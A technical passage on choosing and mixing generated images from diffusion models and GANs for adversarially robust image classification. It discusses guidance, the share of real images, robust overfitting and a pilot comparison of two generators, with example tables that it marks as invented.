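InfoNCE has a drawback for this purpose because it also pushes an image away from others of its own class. Another version, hard negative mining, concentrates on the images most similar to the current one, which are "hard" to tell apart from it, and corrects for those that probably share its class. Pushing these similar images apart tends to produce images that are easier to classify.

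In two-class simulations, neither loss separated the classes reliably without labels, and the samples of each class formed a ring. A version given the true classes did separate them. In one illustration with hard negative mining, the guided samples also varied much less, so this method may reduce variety in a similar way to a confidence filter.

Ouyang and colleagues tested guidance on CIFAR-10 by training a WRN-28-10 and evaluating it with AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. The baseline without generated images was 50.42%.

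| Generated images | DDIM | DDIM, guided | DDPM | DDPM, guided |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50,000 | 56.29 | 56.60 | 56.30 | 56.18 |
| 200,000 | 57.83 | 58.24 | 58.28 | 58.62 |
| 1 million | 59.85 | 59.99 | 59.03 | 59.74 |

Guidance helped in five of the six comparisons. With 50,000 DDPM images, guided images did slightly worse than unguided ones, although the paper claims an improvement at every size. The clearest gain was 0.71 points with one million DDPM images, where the standard deviations were 0.16 and 0.26. With DDIM at the same size, the gain was 0.14 points, less than the standard deviation of either result.

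Results were similar for images of traffic signs. Adding DDPM images raised robust accuracy from 46.03% to 56.01%, and guidance raised it to 56.27%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, guidance improved both clean and robust accuracy in most settings.

The method was meant to reduce the number of images needed, and it does so to a limited extent. Based on interpolation on a logarithmic scale, 200,000 guided DDIM images were as useful as about 280,000 unguided ones, and 200,000 guided DDPM images were as useful as about 415,000. Computing the extra gradient at every step offsets part of that saving. By comparison, increasing the number of unguided images from 200,000 to one million added 2.02 points with DDIM and 0.75 with DDPM.

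Guidance also makes labelling less reliable. Ouyang and colleagues found that adding it sometimes changed the category of the image generated from the same noise. Anyone who uses guidance when requesting specific classes should therefore check the labels afterwards.

### Choosing hard images

The opposite approach is to select images that a robust classifier gets wrong or barely gets right. Wang and colleagues suggest that such images are part of the reason EDM helps. As they added more generated images, accuracy fell on the training set and rose on the test set, and they concluded that some of the generated images are hard to classify robustly. But training accuracy would also fall if the images were of ordinary difficulty and too numerous for the network to memorise, so the result is weak evidence for selecting hard ones.

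The theory behind contrastive guidance favours well-separated classes, but it does not show that hard images are useless to a neural network, because it assumes a different training method. The linear classifier in that theory averages its training images, so an image far from the boundary has a large influence, whereas such an image has almost no influence in adversarial training with cross-entropy.

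A wrong label also makes an image look hard, so selecting for difficulty risks favouring mislabelled images. Suppose 4% of the labels in a set are wrong and someone keeps only the 10% of images with the highest loss under attack. If that 10% includes all the mislabelled images, 40% of the selected labels are wrong. Anyone selecting hard images should therefore check the labels first, for example by removing images on which two independent classifiers disagree.

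A generator could also produce informative images directly. Active learning chooses which examples to label using an acquisition function, which scores how much a model could learn from each one. Ouyang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, replacing the contrastive loss with such a function. The sampler would then move each image towards a higher score while the diffusion model kept it realistic. However, a function that rewards uncertainty could produce ambiguous images with no correct label.

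## Mixing generated with real images and testing the set

Gowal and colleagues draw each training example from a single mixture of real and generated images. With probability α, the example is a real training image with its correct label. Otherwise, it is a generated image labeled by a classifier. Raising α makes the images more realistic and the labels more accurate, but it also reduces novelty, because more of each batch repeats the 50,000 photographs already in the training set.

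A CIFAR-10 run of 400 epochs, with 50,000 images per epoch, uses 20 million images, counting repeats. If 30% of them are real, each real image appears 120 times and each of one million generated images appears 14 times. If 80% are real, each real image appears 320 times and each generated image 4 times.

### What the best share shows about a generator

A weaker generator should need more real images, because its own are less realistic. The robust accuracies that Gowal and colleagues measured for a WRN-28-10 show how much more BigGAN depends on real images than DDPM does:

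| Generator | Generated images only | Best mixture | Real images only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DDPM | 58.43% | 60.73% | 54.44% |
| BigGAN | 43.34% | 55.99% | 54.44% |

Training on one million DDPM images alone beat training on the 50,000 real images by about 4 points, and mixing in real images added another 2.3. BigGAN images alone did 11 points worse than the real ones. They were useful only when mixed with real images, which added 12.65 points.

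The best share for the blurred Gaussian samples was 80%. The next table gives the shares that researchers used for other sets of one million images, as Wang and colleagues list them for the same network.

| Dataset | Generator | Real share | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SVHN | DDPM | 40% | 60.90% |
| SVHN | EDM | 20% | 61.85% |
| TinyImageNet | EDM trained on TinyImageNet | 40% | 23.40% |
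| TinyImageNet | DDPM trained on ImageNet | 30% | 26.66% |
| TinyImageNet | EDM trained on ImageNet | 20% | 31.30% |

On both datasets, the generated sets that gave higher robust accuracy were used with a smaller share of real images. This fits the expected pattern, but two groups chose these shares, and they may not have searched equally thoroughly for the best value.

The best share of real images also depends on how many there are, because a generator can add less that is new to a large dataset. On ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues used 80% real images with a diffusion model, the same share that suited the Gaussian blurs on CIFAR-10.

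Sehwag and colleagues chose 0.4 as the weight of real images in the loss, although real images made up half of each batch. Using 0.4 as the batch proportion instead will give a slightly different mixture.

The best share of generated images means little without the accuracy it leads to. If a generator only copied the training set, every share would give about the same accuracy, and which one came out highest would be due to chance.

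### Comparing generated and real test images

A simple check is to train a classifier on generated images only, then attack it on both unseen generated images and the real test set. Gowal and colleagues found that robust accuracy was 5.74 points higher on the generated images for one million DDPM images, and 51.61 points higher for BigGAN.

A large gap between robust accuracy on generated images and on real ones shows that robustness learned on the generated images does not carry over to real ones. The generated images may be too easy, too similar to one another, or consistently different from photographs.

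A generator that copies its training images can also produce a large gap. When Wang and colleagues trained on real images only, final robust accuracy was nearly 60 points higher on the training images than on the test images. If a generator returned copies of those training images, the "unseen" generated images would be images the classifier had already trained on. Searching for near-identical training images can distinguish copying from the other causes.

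A small gap between robust accuracy on held-out generated images and on real images is reassuring only if robust accuracy on real images is high, because wrong labels can hide a gap by lowering the score on generated images. For example, if a fifth of the generated images are randomly mislabeled, even a perfect classifier would score only 80% on the held-out ones.

### Watching for robust overfitting

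Rebuffi and colleagues tested whether generated images prevent robust overfitting, the decline in robust test accuracy late in training. They cut the learning rate to a tenth two thirds of the way through training. Robust accuracy jumps at this point, but with only real images it soon starts to fall. They added images from DDPM, BigGAN and VDVAE separately, tuning the share of real images for each. Only the DDPM images kept robust accuracy stable after the learning rate cut.

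This check needs the network's current weights rather than averaged ones, because weight averaging slows the decline and can make a poor set look better than it is. Rebuffi and colleagues did not use weight averaging for this comparison.

The number of generated images matters as well as the generator. Wang and colleagues added different numbers of EDM images to CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy at the epoch that did best on validation images and at the end of training.

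| EDM images added | Best epoch | Last epoch | Change (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 54.37% | 45.29% | −9.08 |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% | −6.86 |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% | −5.43 |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% | −0.80 |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% | +0.01 |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% | +0.15 |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% | 0.00 |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% | −0.02 |

Even a good generator fails the check with only 100,000 images, so two generators should be compared using the same number of images from each. If a million images still lead to a clear decline, the set is probably much less varied than its size suggests.

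Stable robust accuracy during training is not enough to recommend an image set, because the peak may still be low. Rebuffi and colleagues found that mixup stopped robust accuracy from declining during training, but without weight averaging it reached a lower peak than ordinary random crops.

### Adding more samples

If transferred robust accuracy still rises as the set grows, more images from the same generator can raise it further. Gowal and colleagues trained on different numbers of DDPM or BigGAN images, with no real images, and found that more samples generally helped with both generators. A rising curve therefore doesn't prove that a generator is good. The accuracy at which the curve levels off is more informative because it reflects the distribution-shift penalty.

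The curve can also level off because training is too short. In the table above, going from 5 million to 50 million images added only 0.48 points. But with 30% real images, a 400-epoch run draws only 14 million generated images, so at least 36 million of the 50 million were never used in training. When Wang and colleagues trained on 20 million images with a larger batch size, extending the run from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%, so EDM had not run out of useful images at 400 epochs.

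### Classifier size and training length

A small classifier may be unable to use what a good generator supplies. Gowal and colleagues added 5 million DDPM images to ImageNet and trained two networks of different depth:

| Network | Epochs | Real images only | With DDPM images | Gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 200 | 42.57% | 42.75% | 0.18 |
| ResNet-152 | 200 | 44.44% | 45.30% | 0.86 |
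| ResNet-152 | 100 | 40.04% | 42.31% | 2.27 |

After 200 epochs, the larger network gained more. This fits the argument that spare capacity lets a classifier benefit from imperfect images, but the evidence is weak because Gowal and colleagues report no repeated runs on ImageNet. If results there varied by 0.39 points between runs, as on CIFAR-10, the 0.68-point difference between the two gains could easily be chance.

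Rebuffi and colleagues found a similar pattern with real photographs. They added 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images to CIFAR-10. Adding CutMix as well lowered the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 63.05% to 62.06% but raised that of the much larger WRN-70-16 from 65.88% to 66.56%. They suggest that the smaller network could not use all the additional data.

On ImageNet, doubling the training of the ResNet-152 on real images alone added 4.4 points, so part of the larger gain at 100 epochs was probably faster learning. Comparing runs of unequal length would give very misleading results:

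- A 200-epoch run with DDPM images is 5.26 points better than a 100-epoch run without them.
- A 100-epoch run with DDPM images is 2.13 points worse than a 200-epoch run without them.

On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that doubling training from 400 to 800 epochs increased the gain in robust accuracy from adding 20 million EDM images from 9.1 to 12.5 percentage points. The best robust accuracy fell from 54.57% to 53.13% without generated images, but rose from 63.69% to 65.66% with them.

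Two generators should be compared at the same training length, and preferably at two lengths. Batch size should match as well, because it sets the number of updates per epoch. A run of 400 epochs with batches of 512 makes as many updates as one of 800 epochs with batches of 1,024, but uses half as many images.

Papers that set records often change several of these things at once. Gowal and colleagues reached 63.58% with a WRN-70-16 and one million DDPM images, and 66.10% with 100 million. The second run lasted 2,000 epochs instead of their usual 400, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the larger set.

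### A pilot with two generators

Someone choosing between generators A and B for CIFAR-10 could run a pilot with a small model such as a ResNet-18. With the settings of Gowal and colleagues, training a ResNet-18 takes 22 minutes on 32 TPU cores, compared with 2.5 hours for a WRN-28-10.

1. Draw 1,010,000 images from each generator, balanced by class, and label both sets by the same method. Set 10,000 of each aside for the comparison with real test images.
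2. Set aside 5,000 real training images for validation. Gowal and colleagues used 1,024, but at 55% robust accuracy a sample that small has a standard error of about 1.6 points. With 5,000 images it is 0.7.
3. Fix the loss, the batch size, the augmentation and the training length. TRADES with a ten-step attack, batches of 1,024 and 400 epochs would match Gowal and colleagues.
4. For each generator, train one classifier at each of five real shares: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Attack them on the validation images with 40 steps of PGD and keep the best share.
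5. Train one more classifier per generator on 250,000 generated images and no real ones. Comparing it with the 0% run from step 4 shows whether more samples still help.
6. Train three new classifiers per generator at its best share, each from a different random start. New runs are necessary because the winner in step 4 may have been lucky.
7. Train three classifiers on real images with ordinary crops and flips, and three with CutMix and weight averaging.
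8. Run AutoAttack on the full test set for the classifiers from steps 6 and 7, and average each group of three.

This makes 24 training runs, or about nine hours on the same hardware, plus the time for the attacks.

If the generators were trained on all 50,000 training images, they have already seen the 5,000 used for validation. A generator that copies its training images would then score too well on the validation images, but not on the test set.

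CutMix belongs in the pilot because it is a simple alternative to a generator. Rebuffi and colleagues found that, together with weight averaging, it raised a WRN-28-10's robust accuracy from 54.44% to 57.50% without any generated images. With ordinary crops and flips, BigGAN and VDVAE images achieved less than this, and StyleGAN2 images achieved only 0.67 points more. CutMix seems unnecessary once training uses a good generated set. With one million EDM images, Wang and colleagues measured 62.81% with CutMix and 63.35% with ordinary augmentation.

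AutoAttack is worth the extra computation in step 8. Against the WRN-28-10 that Gowal and colleagues trained with one million DDPM images, its first attack alone left robust accuracy at 63.53%, and the second lowered it by 2.8 points to 60.73%. For their other CIFAR-10 models at the same budget, the second attack removed between 2.2 and 2.3 points. Relying on a single fast attack could therefore distort a comparison between models by about half a point.

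The following validation results are invented to show how the choice of share works:

| Real share | Generator A | Generator B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 54.1% | 47.0% |
| 20% | 55.8% | 51.3% |
| 40% | 56.0% | 53.0% |
| 60% | 54.9% | 53.9% |
| 80% | 53.2% | 53.1% |

Generator A does best when real images make up 40% of each batch, and generator B does best at 60%. At these settings, A leads by 2.1 points. If both had used 40%, A's lead would have looked like 3 points. At 80%, it would have almost disappeared, because most of each batch would have been the same real images.

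Suppose AutoAttack then gives these results, also invented:

| Training images | Three runs | Mean |
|---|---|---:|
| Real, ordinary augmentation | 50.4%, 50.9%, 50.6% | 50.6% |
| Real, CutMix | 52.1%, 52.4%, 52.2% | 52.2% |
| Real and generator A | 54.6%, 54.9%, 54.2% | 54.6% |
| Real and generator B | 52.9%, 53.3%, 52.6% | 52.9% |

The baseline spread of 0.39 points for a WRN-28-10 helps to decide which differences count. If s is the standard deviation between runs and n is the number of runs per group, a difference between two means should be larger than about

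$$2s\sqrt{2/n}.$$

With s = 0.39, this threshold is 1.10 points for single runs, 0.64 for three runs and 0.49 for five. A's lead of 1.6 points over B is clear. B's lead of 0.7 points over CutMix is only just above the three-run threshold, so two more runs of each would be sensible before paying for B's images.

The spread may differ for a ResNet-18, and three runs are too few to estimate it well. The spread for a WRN-28-10 was only 0.12 points with EDM images, so 0.39 is a cautious value for mixtures with a good generated set.

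A and B could rank differently with a larger classifier or longer training. If the final model will be a WRN-70-16, training that network once per generator is a useful check, provided the difference is large enough to show in single runs.

### Signs of failure

Most problems that a pilot reveals have more than one possible cause. The last column gives a test that helps to distinguish the causes.

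| Sign | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy is much higher on new generated images than on real test images | Easy or repetitive images, a consistent difference from photographs, or copying | Search for near copies in the training set |
| Robust accuracy is low on both generated and real images | Wrong labels, or too little training | Check a sample of labels by hand, then train for longer |
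| The best real share is 80% or more | Unrealistic images, or a real dataset that is already large | Train on the generated images alone |
| The set works well alone but adds nothing to the real images | Copies of the training images | Search for near copies |
| Robust accuracy falls after the learning rate drops | Too few images, or too little variety among them | Add samples and see whether the fall shrinks |
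| More samples bring no improvement | A limit of the generator, too short a run, or too small a classifier | Train for longer, then try a larger network |
| The gain shrinks as training gets longer | Images that mainly speed up learning | Compare both runs after they have stopped improving |
| The gain disappears under AutoAttack | An earlier attack that was too weak | Repeat the comparison of shares with a stronger attack |
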